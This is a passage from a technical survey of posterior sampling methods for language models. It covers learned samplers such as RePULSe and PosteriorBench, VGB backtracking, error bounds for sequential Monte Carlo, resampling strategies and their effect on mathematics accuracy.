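*Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) later built on the contrastive loss to generate text under constraints. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified version of the loss to find a model's bad responses during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces one, which happens less often as training succeeds.

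RePULSe trains a second model, q, to sample from the current policy multiplied by exp(−r/β), a target that favours low rewards. The main model then learns to avoid these samples. The second model minimises KL(target ‖ q) to find as many kinds of bad response as possible. A pass-or-fail target worked less well in limited tests, possibly because some batches contained no failures to learn from.

Researchers tested RePULSe on models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, with the larger one writing up to 100 tokens. It improved the trade-off between average performance and the frequency of very bad responses for both models. One baseline looked for bad responses using the main model's own samples, so the learned sampler seems to contribute to the gain. But the researchers warn that bad responses may be harder to find with larger models and with models that already rarely produce them.

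Amortised inference has also helped a much larger model, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (2025) trains workflows made of several language-model calls, whose intermediate steps are missing from the training data. Learning to infer those steps consistently improved results on three tasks, though better task results don't show that the samples are close to a posterior.

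*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurements. They drew 50 million responses of up to 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 prompts, and searched them for behaviours such as swearing or mentioning ChatGPT. The matching responses are exact samples from the base model conditioned on the behaviour. The behaviours in the 21 tasks range in frequency from about one response in ten to one in 100,000.

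The only feedback each method gets is whether a response shows the behaviour. A finished sampler must show the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses. The benchmark then measures both KL divergences over only the responses that show it. Including the invalid responses would add at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, to KL(σ ‖ q). Each response can contribute at most 50 nats to the estimate of KL(σ ‖ q), and a sampler that misses the 10% threshold scores about 50.

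The baseline samples from the base model until it has enough examples of the behaviour, then fine-tunes on them. Xun and colleagues compared it with CTL, three relatives of DPG, and GFlowNet fine-tuning, which trains a model to produce each valid response in proportion to its base probability. None of these methods beat the baseline at the same budget, except GFlowNet at its largest budget, where its KL(q ‖ σ) was lower by less than one standard error.

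Much of the difference comes from complete failures on the rarest behaviours, where the methods found few examples to learn from. The average scores therefore reflect both how often training succeeds and how accurate the sampler is when it does. The 2024 experiments avoided this problem by using graded classifier scores. Xun and colleagues argue that binary labels are more realistic, since most behaviours of interest either happen or don't.

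They also tested methods that need no training, such as choosing among system prompts written by a language model or adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations. These methods use far less computation but stop improving after about 100,000 model calls. Fine-tuning on exact samples matches them after about a million calls. The table shows results for one task, which is to swear when answering a question about the phrase "get sandbagged". The base model does this about once in 18,000 responses.

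| Sampler | Model calls to build it | KL(σ ‖ q), capped | KL(q ‖ σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on exact samples | 3,700,000 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Selected system prompt | 19,000 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Steering vector | 33,000 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The fine-tuned model wrote a plausible definition containing a swear word, much like the real samples, while the steered model wrote gibberish. But finding about 200 examples of the behaviour takes 3.7 million calls, and the reason to build a sampler is to avoid that search.

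Part of the error seems to come from steering too strongly. Xun and colleagues mixed each sampler's next-token predictions with the base model's for the first few tokens, then let the base model finish the response. This lowered both KL divergences for every method they tried it on.

Training took too much compute to repeat on larger models, so only the methods that need no training were tested on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and the KL remained high. Longer responses were also harder: every method did worse than on the main benchmark when the 0.8-billion-parameter model wrote responses of up to 2,048 tokens, tested on two behaviours that only a language-model judge could recognise. Part of the increase in KL is because KL adds up over tokens, but fine-tuning on exact samples was also not yet effective within its budget.

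## What happens when the look-ahead estimate is slightly wrong?

A trained twist always contains some error. A per-token sampler uses the twist at every token, so errors that hardly matter at one step can greatly change the distribution of a long response. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with two small examples and propose a sampler that limits this effect by sometimes deleting tokens it has already written.

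### Overrating one letter

The first example again uses random strings of a, b and c, with c banned. When k letters remain, a prefix without a c has a true look-ahead value of (2/3)^k. Suppose the estimate is correct for prefixes that end in b but too high by a factor of 1 + ε for prefixes that end in a. The per-token sampler still never writes c, but it writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2.

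With ε = 0.1 this probability is 52.4%, and the TV from the target for a single letter is 0.024. But every letter is biased toward a. In a string of T letters, the expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to T, while the random variation in their number grows in proportion to √T. The TV for the whole string therefore grows roughly in proportion to ε√T until it nears its maximum of 1. It is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Using the exact potential at the end corrects only the last letter.

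Larger errors also make many good responses very rare. With ε = 1, the sampler writes "a" two thirds of the time. Every 100-letter string with 50 or fewer a's has at most about 1/360 of its correct probability, and these strings make up more than half of the target distribution.

If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth, the total variation distance between q and σ after T steps is at most ½√T log(1 + ε), so it grows no faster than √T. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound for averages of exponentials, each step adds at most ½(log(1 + ε))² to KL(q ‖ σ). Summing over the T steps and applying Pinsker's inequality gives the bound on total variation.

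### An estimate that arrives one token late

In the second example, the base model writes T random binary digits, the reward is the share of 1s, and β is 1/T. The potential exp(r/β) is then e raised to the number of 1s, so under σ each digit is a 1 with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%.

Now suppose that the estimate for a prefix leaves out its last digit:

ψ(sv) = ψ*(s).

This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86. But it gives both candidates for the next digit the same score, which cancels when the sampler renormalises. The sampler therefore samples from the base model, producing 1s half the time. The sampler scores 0.50 on the objective J, while σ scores 0.62, and this gap is the same at every length. The estimate reflects each digit only one step later, when the sampler can no longer change it because it only moves forward.

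A real network could easily have this fault, because some mistakes become obvious only after the next token, and a network learns to recognise obvious mistakes first.

### Why consistent estimates do not accumulate error

Errors build up in both examples because the estimates don't satisfy the recursion, in which each look-ahead value is the average of the values one token later. In the three-letter example, the estimate after an a is (1 + ε) times the true value, but the average of the estimates one letter later is only (1 + ε/2) times the true value.

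An estimate that obeys the recursion is consistent. It is then the exact look-ahead value for some other potential, namely the scores ψ(y) that it gives to finished responses. The local normaliser at each prefix s equals ψ(s), so the intermediate estimates cancel:

q(y) = p0(y) × ψ(y₁)/ψ(∅) × ψ(y₁y₂)/ψ(y₁) × … × ψ(y)/ψ(y₁…y_{T−1}) = p0(y) ψ(y)/ψ(∅),

where ∅ is the empty prefix. Only the errors in the final scores remain. If those scores are within a factor of 1 + ε of the true potential, the TV from σ is at most ε/(2 + ε). For ε = 0.1 this is 0.048, whatever the length.

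A trained policy π gives a consistent estimate automatically if we define its values by

ψ(sv) = ψ(s) × π(v | s)/p0(v | s).

The recursion holds because π's next-token probabilities add up to one, and reweighting each token with these values samples from π. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier evidence that such implicit values guide individual tokens better than a separate value network does.

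However, implicit values may be harder to learn accurately. In the three-letter example, a policy that writes "a" 52.4% of the time is nearly right at each letter, but its implied value for a string of 100 a's is about 105 times too high. The small errors accumulate in the value, so the guarantee is no longer much use. The values are also consistent only for the base model in the denominator. If we divide a small tuned model's probabilities by those of its untuned version and use the ratio to steer a larger model, the values are no longer consistent.

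### A sampler that can delete its last token

The alternative is to keep an inconsistent estimate and change the sampler. VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, takes a random walk over prefixes. From a prefix s, each possible move has a weight:

- delete the last token: ψ(s)
- append the token v: p0(v | s) ψ(sv)

VGB picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. It can only append to the empty prefix and only delete from a finished response. When the true potential is available, VGB uses φ instead of the estimate for finished responses. The version in the proofs also stays in place half the time, which ensures that the walk settles to a fixed distribution.

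Without the option to delete, the method is ordinary per-token reweighting. It generalises a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to constraint problems. They showed that rough estimates of the number of solutions are enough to sample solutions almost uniformly. Their walk is the special case with a uniform base model and a potential of 0 or 1.

Deletion makes the late estimate in the second example useful. After a 0, the estimates one step ahead are low compared with ψ(s), so VGB deletes the 0 in 65% of its moves, compared with only 41% for a 1.

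### Why the target stays exact

Picture the prefixes as a tree, with a link between each prefix and every one-token extension of it. Give the link between s and sv the weight

p0(sv) ψ(sv).

Dividing the weights of all the links at s by p0(s) gives VGB's transition rule. Each link has the same weight in both directions, so in the long run VGB's random walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's links. A finished response y has only one link, with weight p0(y)φ(y), so the walk's long-run visits to finished responses follow σ exactly.

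Errors in the intermediate estimates change how much time the walk spends on unfinished prefixes and how quickly it converges, but they don't change the target σ. If the final scores are also estimates, the walk converges to a distribution proportional to p0(y)ψ(y) instead. Its probabilities differ from σ's by a factor of at most the square of the largest error factor in the final scores, regardless of sequence length.

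*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applies the same principle to continuous generation with diffusion models. Estimates guide the intermediate steps, but the last step uses only the final reward, so the target remains exact. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends the walk to models that fill in tokens in any order. In this setting, the walk can also start from a finished text and repair it. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader class of random processes that can rewind.

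### How long the walk takes

With exact estimates, VGB is equally likely to append or delete a token at every unfinished prefix except the empty one. The length of the text therefore follows an unbiased random walk, which takes T² moves on average to first complete a response of T tokens. For 17 tokens that is about 300 moves, and for 1,000 it is a million.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a guarantee for estimates that are within a factor of 1 + ε of the truth at every prefix, with exact final scores. After a number of moves of order

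T² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ),

ignoring further logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished response with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)T). Given that it is, its distribution is within a TV of δ of σ. If the walk stops at an unfinished prefix, the sampler has to start again, which may take on the order of T attempts and brings the total to order T³. Making the walk linger at finished responses reduces this to T², which may be close to the limit for algorithms of this kind.

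The error factor affects only the running time. In the example with the late estimate, (1.86)⁴ is about 12, so the bound on the number of moves is about 12 times higher than with exact estimates. Rejection sampling needs no estimates, but its running time in this example grows exponentially with length. The number of particles that particle methods need also depends on the size of these errors.

Counting moves also understates the work. At each move, VGB scores every possible next token if the vocabulary is small. If the vocabulary is large, it can use rejection sampling instead, and the amount of work then depends on the largest ratio between a token's probability under σ and its probability under the base model.

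### Which errors the guarantee allows

No training method ensures that an estimate is accurate at every prefix. A second theorem asks only that the ratios ψ/ψ* and ψ*/ψ both average at most 1 + ε over prefixes drawn from σ, at each length. It doesn't need exact final scores. The result is also weaker. Apart from a share δ of the target's probability, VGB gives each response at least

δ / ( 48 T (1 + ε)² )

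of its correct probability. This rules out the exponentially small probabilities of the three-letter example, and a user who wants one high-scoring response can then apply best-of-N to VGB's output. But for 100 tokens and δ = 0.1, the guaranteed share is only about 1/48,000. The required number of moves is of order T⁵/δ⁴, which is 10¹⁴ in this case before constants. The theorem shows that the cost need not grow exponentially with length, but it doesn't provide a usable budget.

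Three weaker conditions, all closer to what training provides, are not enough for any efficient algorithm:

- **A small average relative error on base-model prefixes.** Suppose σ puts at least half of its probability on one string that starts with T/2 zeros, and the base model writes random digits. Base-model samples almost never start that way, so an estimate can have a tiny average error while containing no information about the rest of the string.
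- **A small absolute error.** If only one string of 100 binary digits is correct, an estimate of zero for every prefix of up to 50 digits is wrong by less than 10⁻¹⁵. A sampler would still have to guess more than half of the string before it got any guidance.
- **A small mean squared error in the soft value, β log ψ.** Even when this error is small on average under both the base model and σ, there are cases in which a quarter of the target gets almost no probability. The proof covers samplers that cannot check the true final reward.

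The usual way to train a value network is to regress final scores on prefixes from the base model, which at best controls the first two kinds of error. If the absolute error is at most εZ everywhere and Z, the base model's average potential, is known, then adding εZ to every estimate is a partial remedy. The new estimates satisfy the average condition of the second theorem, with 2ε in place of ε, and none is close to zero on a prefix that can still end well.

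### Tests with trained estimates

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stop VGB as soon as it reaches a finished response. Stopping early saves time, but the theorems don't cover it and it can bias the output. The bias is small in the three-letter example. With ε = 0.1 and exact final scores, the TV distance stays below 0.02 at any length, because the walk usually returns to the early letters many times before it finishes. The per-token sampler's TV distance reaches 0.19 at 100 letters.

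They first trained small networks on this three-letter task, using 500, 1,000 or 10,000 base-model samples and strings of 5 to 10 letters. Both VGB and per-token reweighting used the exact constraint at the last letter, so every output was valid. VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target, and its advantage grew with length. The number of moves VGB made grew roughly as the square of the length with the largest training set, but seemed to grow considerably faster with the smallest.

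Another synthetic task reproduces the late estimate with a trained network. The base model writes binary digits in blocks of four or five, and the last digit of each block is 0 if the others contain an even number of 1s. A string is valid if every block ends in 0. The network quickly learned to check the last digit but was slow to learn the parity of the digits before it. During that stage of training, the per-token sampler could only guess the digit that decided the parity, so it rarely produced a valid string with eight to ten blocks. VGB backtracked from wrong guesses and found valid strings in less wall-clock time, and its advantage grew with string length.

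### Completing brackets

The most detailed results are for a transformer trained from scratch on balanced strings of 32 brackets. Four fifths of the brackets in its training data were square. The researchers gave it a 16-character opening of only round brackets, which it completed correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained value networks on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 completions with each method. No method could check the final string.

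The comparison included block best-of-N, which Mudgal and colleagues use to choose among short continuations. Block rejection sampling instead picks a continuation at random, with probability proportional to its value. A step is one move for VGB and one generated token for the other methods.

| Method | Steps per completion | Correct (%) | Distinct correct completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 2.8 | 43 |
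| Per-token reweighting | 17 | 58.0 | 132 |
| Block best-of-8, one token at a time | 136 | 97.5 | 18 |
| Block best-of-32, eight tokens at a time | 544 | 89.9 | 70 |
| Block rejection sampling, 32 candidates, eight tokens | 544 | 69.3 | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2 | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4 | 120 |

Block best-of-8 is slightly more accurate than VGB, but it keeps producing the same few completions. Among the methods in the table without momentum, only VGB has both accuracy above 90% and more than 100 distinct correct completions. Momentum makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, which cuts its steps by a factor of five.

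The per-token sampler often made its first mistake between the fourth and eighth of 17 tokens, and the average trained value estimate fell soon afterwards. VGB could therefore detect many errors well before the end.

Whether VGB is worth the computation depends on whether a checker is available. With a checker for balanced brackets, a user could rerun the per-token sampler until it succeeded. This would take about 30 steps on average, and the output would be valid but biased. Rerunning the base model instead would take about 600 steps and give exact samples from σ.

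A second test made this comparison on 12 unusual openings, with exact final scores for every method. Error was measured as how far the positions of the opening brackets were from their distribution under σ. VGB's error was lower than the per-token sampler's on all 12 openings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. VGB also used fewer steps than rejection sampling, which has no bias, on 10 of the 12, averaging 416 against 604. These strings were short, and the saving should grow quickly for longer or rarer targets. The version with momentum was much faster, but its error was about the same as the per-token sampler's.

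### Python tests and a missing letter

The results are more mixed with a pretrained language model. Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write a valid test case, in at most 32 tokens, for a Python function that appends an item to a list. A value network trained on 50,000 responses guided both samplers, and both could check the finished test. The researchers compared 1,000 valid outputs per method with samples from the target, and repeated this 20 times.

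VGB came closer than per-token reweighting to the target's distribution of list lengths, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2, a difference of about two standard errors. Per-token reweighting did slightly better on the types of object in the lists, but by less than the standard error. The share of distinct outputs was practically the same, at 37.4% for VGB and 37.0% for per-token reweighting. VGB's advantage in accuracy disappeared when the network received only the base model's internal state at the last token, instead of an average over all the tokens so far.

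VGB can also work without a trained network. In the last experiment, the same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter e, which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unguided attempts. The estimate was zero for a prefix containing an e, and otherwise α raised to the number of tokens left. Under ordinary masking, α cancels out. In VGB, the odds of deleting the last token rather than appending another are α/Z_t, where Z_t is the local normaliser. VGB therefore tends to backtrack when the mask removes almost all of the next-token probability. In the PyTorch example, Z_t was 0.004 after `matrix_`, so with α = 0.3 VGB would delete the last token 99% of the time.

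GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking across a broad range of α, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability. The advantage in probability grew as sentence length increased from 8 to 32 tokens.

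## How many particles are enough?

With infinitely many particles, SMC samples from the posterior exactly, even if its twist is poor. Practical systems mostly use between 4 and 64 particles. Golowich and colleagues prove bounds on the error with a finite number of particles, using two conditions that describe how hard a problem is.

### Two conditions and an error bound

The first condition limits how much more likely than the base model the posterior can make any single next token:

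σ(v | s) / p0(v | s) = ψ*(sv) / ψ*(s) ≤ C.

We call the left-hand side the step ratio. If the posterior requires a token that the base model writes 1% of the time, the ratio is 100, and a sampler that draws from the base model needs about 100 particles for one of them to contain that token.

The second condition limits how far the estimated prefix distributions lie from the true ones. Let σ_t again be the distribution of the first t tokens under the posterior, and π_t the distribution proportional to p0(s)ψ(s). The proof measures the distance between them by the chi-squared divergence,

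χ²(σ_t ‖ π_t) = E_σt[ σ_t(s) / π_t(s) ] − 1 = E_σt[ ψ/ψ* ] × E_σt[ ψ*/ψ ] − 1,

which is zero when they are equal. An estimate that is twice too high on half of the posterior's prefixes, and otherwise correct, gives 1.5 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.125. An estimate that is a thousand times too low on just 1% of them gives 9.9, because the sampler will usually drop those prefixes.

If the divergence is at most D at every length, the output of SMC with N particles, averaged over runs, satisfies

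TV ≤ T √( C (1 + D) / N ).

Reaching a TV of 0.1 requires 100² × 2 / 0.1², or two million, particles for a 100-token response with a step ratio of at most 2 and perfect look-ahead (D = 0).

This is far more than necessary in this case. A lemma in the proof bounds the TV by half the average of |Ẑ/Z − 1|, where Ẑ is the sampler's estimate of Z. With perfect look-ahead, each step multiplies Ẑ by an average of N ratios that lie between 0 and 2 and have mean 1, so each ratio has a variance of at most 1. After 100 steps, the relative variance of Ẑ is at most (1 + 1/N)^100 − 1, so about 2,550 particles are enough for a TV of 0.1.

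The shortcut fails when the look-ahead is imperfect. Golowich and colleagues construct a case in which C and D are both at most 2 but the variance of the running estimate of Z grows exponentially with length. Their proof doesn't rely on the variance, so its bound is looser but still holds in such cases.

A second version of the bound allows for rare, extreme errors. If the twist is zero on 0.1% of the posterior's prefixes at each length, the chi-squared divergence is infinite, so the first bound is useless. The second version counts those prefixes as lost and adds their share to the error at each step, for a total of about 0.1 over 100 tokens. The two averages in the formula for χ² also appear in VGB's second theorem, but here they guarantee closeness in TV, whereas VGB's theorem guarantees only a small share of each response's probability.

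### Why perfect look-ahead is not enough for standard SMC

With an exact twist, one particle drawn from the exact next-token rule is a perfect sample. Standard SMC instead draws from the base model and relies on weights, so the number of particles it needs grows at least in proportion to √T.

The proof uses random binary digits, where each 1 doubles the potential, so each digit is a 1 with probability 2/3 under the posterior. With two particles and one digit, both particles draw a 1 with probability 1/4, and the sampler then always returns a 1. They differ with probability 1/2, and the sampler then returns the 1 with probability 2/3. Otherwise both draw a 0. The sampler therefore returns a 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 7/12, which is below the correct 2/3.

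SMC keeps this bias because it divides each weight by the total. With two particles, a run in which both drew a 1 should count for more than a run in which neither did, but the division gives both runs the same influence. With N particles, SMC produces on average about 0.15/N too few 1s per digit. If the sampler resamples at every step, this shortfall recurs independently at each digit, so the expected number of missing 1s grows in proportion to T/N, while the random variation in the number of 1s grows only in proportion to √T.

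| Particles | Chance of a 1 (correct: 0.667) | TV, 100 digits | TV, 10,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.583 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.662 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

In an example designed to be difficult for SMC, 13 particles are enough to bring the TV below 0.1 for 100 digits. The general bound requires more than a million.

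The result also depends on the proposal. A sampler that can score the whole vocabulary can use the twist-induced proposal, which gives all particles equal weight when the twist is exact. If the sampler resamples only when the weights become uneven, it never resamples in this example and makes no error.

### Adding rejection sampling

When scoring every token is too slow, Golowich and colleagues repair SMC with rejection sampling. To build the next set of particles, their sampler repeats the following until it has N of them:

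- pick one of the current particles at random
- extend it by one token v from the base model
- keep the result with probability ψ(sv) / (η ψ(s)), where η is a constant at least as large as any ratio ψ(sv)/ψ(s)

In the digit example, the ratio is 4/3 for a 1 and 2/3 for a 0. With η = 4/3, the sampler always keeps a 1 and keeps a 0 half the time, so two thirds of the digits it keeps are 1s. A particle's chance of being kept doesn't depend on what the others drew, so the shortfall disappears. With one particle and an exact twist, the method samples exactly.

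Its error bound is

TV ≤ ( √χ²_1 + … + √χ²_T ) / √N,

where χ²_t is the divergence at length t. This is zero for a perfect twist. If the divergence is 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the bound requires 10,000 particles for a TV of 0.1, compared with about two million for standard SMC with C = 2. At 0.0001 it requires 100. The sampler makes about N × T × η draws in total, so a large step ratio still costs time, although it no longer enters the error.

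Another remedy is to accept the output of a whole run with probability proportional to Ẑ and otherwise start again. In the example with two particles and one digit, the average weight is 2 if both drew a 1, 1.5 if one did and 1 if neither did. Accepting runs in these proportions raises the chance of a 1 from 7/12 to exactly 2/3. If the twist is within a constant factor of the truth at every prefix, the remaining error falls exponentially as N grows, and the number of particles needed is roughly proportional to T instead of T².

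### When the estimate comes too late

Neither repair removes the dependence on length when the twist is wrong by a constant factor. Golowich and colleagues prove that no particle method can remove it if the method chooses which particles to keep at step t without using scores from later steps. They call such methods myopic, in a broader sense than usual. Twisted SMC is myopic in this sense, even though its scores are look-ahead estimates, because it never goes back to a particle it has dropped.

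The proof starts from the earlier example in which the estimate reflects each digit one step late, so with a single particle each digit is a guess. For two particles, the construction divides the text into blocks. The estimate reflects a block's first digit only at the end of the block, and the digits in between form a copy of the one-particle problem. If both particles begin the block with the same digit, that digit is a blind guess. If they begin with different digits, each first digit has only one particle, which fails on the digits in between. The construction for three particles puts copies of the two-particle problem inside longer blocks, and so on.

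The estimates in this construction are never wrong by more than a factor of e³, about 20, and the step ratio is at most 2. Even so, for large enough T, a myopic method with

log T / (4 log log T)

particles or fewer cannot guarantee a TV below 1/3. This formula grows extremely slowly. For a million tokens it gives 1.3, and the construction that defeats three particles is over 500,000 digits long. The theorem shows that no fixed number of particles is enough for every length, but it has no bearing on responses of ordinary length. The best guarantee under the same accuracy condition needs a number roughly proportional to T, and the true requirement lies somewhere between.

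### Testing the conditions by switching prompts

To check the theory on a real language model, Golowich and colleagues chose a task where sampling from the posterior and computing ψ* are both easy. The base model is Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt, and the target is the same model with another. The potential of a response is the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts, and the look-ahead value of a prefix is the same ratio for that prefix.

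To measure the error, they averaged the log-probability of the token at each position under both prompts, once over SMC's responses and once over true target responses, and added up the absolute differences.

One test kept the twist exact and varied the target across 50 requests for a story in different styles. SMC generated 32 tokens with 32 particles. The largest step ratio was too large to compute, so the researchers used the per-token KL from the target to the base model instead. The error clearly rose with this KL.

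The other test kept the target fixed and varied the twist. Both prompts were the same request for a story, so the base model alone would have sampled the target perfectly. Each of 50 faulty twists pulled the story towards another style, such as a news article, and the pull faded to nothing by the last of 64 tokens. SMC's error correlated at 0.81 with KL(σ_t ‖ π_t) measured halfway through. Three other sets of prompts gave similar results.

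In a third experiment, SMC's average error fell as the number of particles rose from 2 to 128, and was consistently lower than the errors of importance sampling and best-of-N.

So both conditions help predict which problems will be harder for SMC, but not how many particles a problem needs. The measured divergences were far larger than the number of particles, and at such values the bound on the TV exceeds 1, which makes it uninformative. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that 32 particles were too few for real closeness in distribution even here. Their measure can also understate the error, since two quite different sets of responses can have the same average log-probabilities.

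### Particles that converge too early

On long reasoning problems, a common failure is that all the particles soon descend from a few that scored well early on. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, trace this to process reward models that are too confident about unfinished solutions. On 128 MATH500 problems, they compared the reward model's scores for the first 1,000 tokens with the actual chance that the finished answer was correct. The scores were consistently too high and made the weights very uneven while the text still gave little evidence of whether the final answer would be correct.

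Their method flattens the weights before resampling whenever the effective sample size is at most half the number of particles, but only in the first half of the solution. The table shows the percentage of AIME 2025 competition problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved under two limits on response length.

| Method | 4,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 6.7 | 16.6 |
| Best-of-N | 13.3 | 28.8 |
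| Ordinary particle filter | 20.0 | 26.6 |
| Particle filter with flattened weights | 18.9 | 38.9 |

The longer limit more than doubled the score of best-of-N but helped the ordinary particle filter much less, as one would expect if its particles had already converged. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 12-point gain from flattening is about four problems. Giannone and colleagues also report that the gain shrinks with more particles, and that flattening can't help when the scores are consistently wrong.

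A short look-ahead extends each particle by one reasoning step, multiplies its weight by the new score and then discards the step. On AIME 2024, this matched the accuracy of flattening alone with a quarter to a half of the particles. The extra step roughly doubles the generation per round, so halving the particles probably saves little computation.

Scores from the language model itself can cause the same problem. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) weights particles by the model's own entropy. It warns that one brief drop in entropy could pull every particle towards a flawed solution, so it also adjusts the weights before resampling.

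The effective sample size cannot reveal this loss after it has happened. If 32 particles are copies of two ancestors and have equal weights, the effective sample size is still 32. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) points out the same mismatch in diffusion language models. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem by changing the resampling rule. Ordinary resampling makes all weights equal, so it must drop many light particles. The paper instead uses an existing rule called Chopthin, which only requires the largest weight to be at most 5.8 times the smallest. Chopthin splits the heaviest particles, drops some of the lightest at random and leaves the rest alone, so the weights remain unequal. On average, the total weight of each particle's descendants equals its old weight, so the target does not change.

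With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, 32 particles produced an average of 15.2 distinct final responses, compared with 13.0 under ordinary resampling. Across three models and five benchmarks, at least one particle had the right answer more often in 13 of 15 settings. But when Ahmadi and colleagues drew the final response by weight, as SMC requires, accuracy rose in seven settings and fell in six. Most of the additional surviving responses had low weights, so a draw by weight seldom picks them.

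### How often to resample

Resampling less often reduces the number of rounds but raises the step ratio, because each step then covers several tokens. In the example with 100 tokens, a ratio of 2 per token and perfect look-ahead, resampling every three tokens lowers the general bound from 2 million particles to about 0.9 million. Resampling every ten tokens raises it to about 10 million, because the ratio for a block of ten can reach 2¹⁰.

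Real systems use much longer blocks, partly to save calls to the reward model. Golowich and colleagues used blocks of 64 tokens on MATH500 and 128 on AIME. They cut each block at the last line break or full stop because their reward model gave unreliable scores for text that stopped mid-sentence or mid-formula.

Power-SMC checks its 64 particles every 64 tokens and resamples if the effective sample size is below 32. Azizi and colleagues found that resampling at every check reduced accuracy on MATH500 by 1.0 point, while never resampling reduced it by 3.6 points. They recommend resampling more often when in doubt. That advice is based on one model and one benchmark, with weights that depend on the language model's own probabilities. The results on AIME suggest being more cautious about resampling early in the response when the reward model is overconfident.

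### Time and memory

Running more particles in parallel increases response time less than it increases computation, because a graphics processor generating a single response spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory and can use the same weights for many particles at once. Across four benchmarks, Azizi and colleagues found that sampling with 64 particles took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as ordinary sampling. On a busy server, the particles compete with other users' requests for capacity, so the increase in response time is closer to the increase in computation.

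Memory also limits the number of particles, because the model caches intermediate results for every token of every particle. Copies of a particle can share this cache up to the point where they diverge. In Power-SMC, resampling 64 particles typically leaves about 14 distinct ones, so the system stores 14 caches and duplicates them only when needed. With Qwen2.5-7B, peak memory was 18.4 GB, only 2.9 GB more than for a single response.

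*Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) divides the cache into pages and resamples by copying references to the pages instead of their contents. With eight particles and Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, this reduced cache use by 72.3%, to about what 2.2 separate responses would need. The saving is large because the particles share most of their text. A sampler that maintained eight independent lines of reasoning would need more memory.

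## Does sampling closer to the posterior give better or safer answers?

A sampler can produce bad responses because it is far from the posterior σ or because σ itself gives them too much probability. If σ produces a harmful response with probability h, a sampler within total variation distance δ of σ produces one with probability between h − δ and h + δ. Sampling closer to σ reduces δ but doesn't change h.

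### Accuracy on mathematics problems

When φ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, every response in σ is correct, so a sampler within a TV distance of 0.1 from σ would be right at least 90% of the time. But a sampler can be accurate without being close to σ. One that always writes the same correct solution is always right, although its TV distance from σ may be nearly 1.

Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with 32 particles to best-of-32 on every MATH500 problem, running each method 100 times per problem. A small Qwen2.5 model wrote the solutions and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored them. Both methods returned the highest-scoring response, so they differed only in that SMC dropped and copied partial solutions during generation. On the vast majority of problems, SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-32, and the results on AIME 2024 and 2025 were similar. Earlier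 comparisons had reported only averages, which could have hidden many problems where SMC does worse.

A more accurate look-ahead may not improve answers further. Golowich and colleagues tested this on ten MATH500 problems by making the reward model's scores sharper or flatter. For each setting, they estimated the chi-squared divergence between the true and estimated prefix distributions and measured the accuracy of a randomly chosen particle. Larger divergence often went with higher accuracy.

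They suspect that sharper scores remove more of the wrong partial solutions, but also some that could have ended well. Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose either of two openings, and finishes correctly 50% of the time after opening A and 10% after opening B. A sampler resamples once, after the opening, and the base model then finishes the solution. With exact look-ahead values, the sampler continues from A 83% of the time and solves the problem 43% of the time. If it raises those values to the fourth power, it almost always continues from A and solves the problem 50% of the time. The divergence rises from 0 to 17 because the sampler almost never continues from B, even though solutions that start with B make up a sixth of σ.

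This doesn't hurt someone who wants one correct answer. Golowich and colleagues conclude that a theory of accuracy should require only that a sampler cover some part of σ. The test is small and changed the scores in only one way, so it doesn't show that errors in look-ahead generally help.

A similar distinction applies to training. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that learning which response is best takes far less data than learning the whole KL-regularised policy, provided the best response is better than the others by a clear margin. The policy's probabilities for the other responses can keep changing long after the best one has been identified.

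### What filtering by reward can achieve

Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, judge samplers by reward instead of distance from σ. They treat the base model as a mixture of writing styles from its training data. Suppose there are ten equally common styles, and only one can produce the best answer, which it does 20% of the time. Each draw from the original prompt then has a 2% chance of producing that answer, so best-of-N needs about 50 draws on average to find it.

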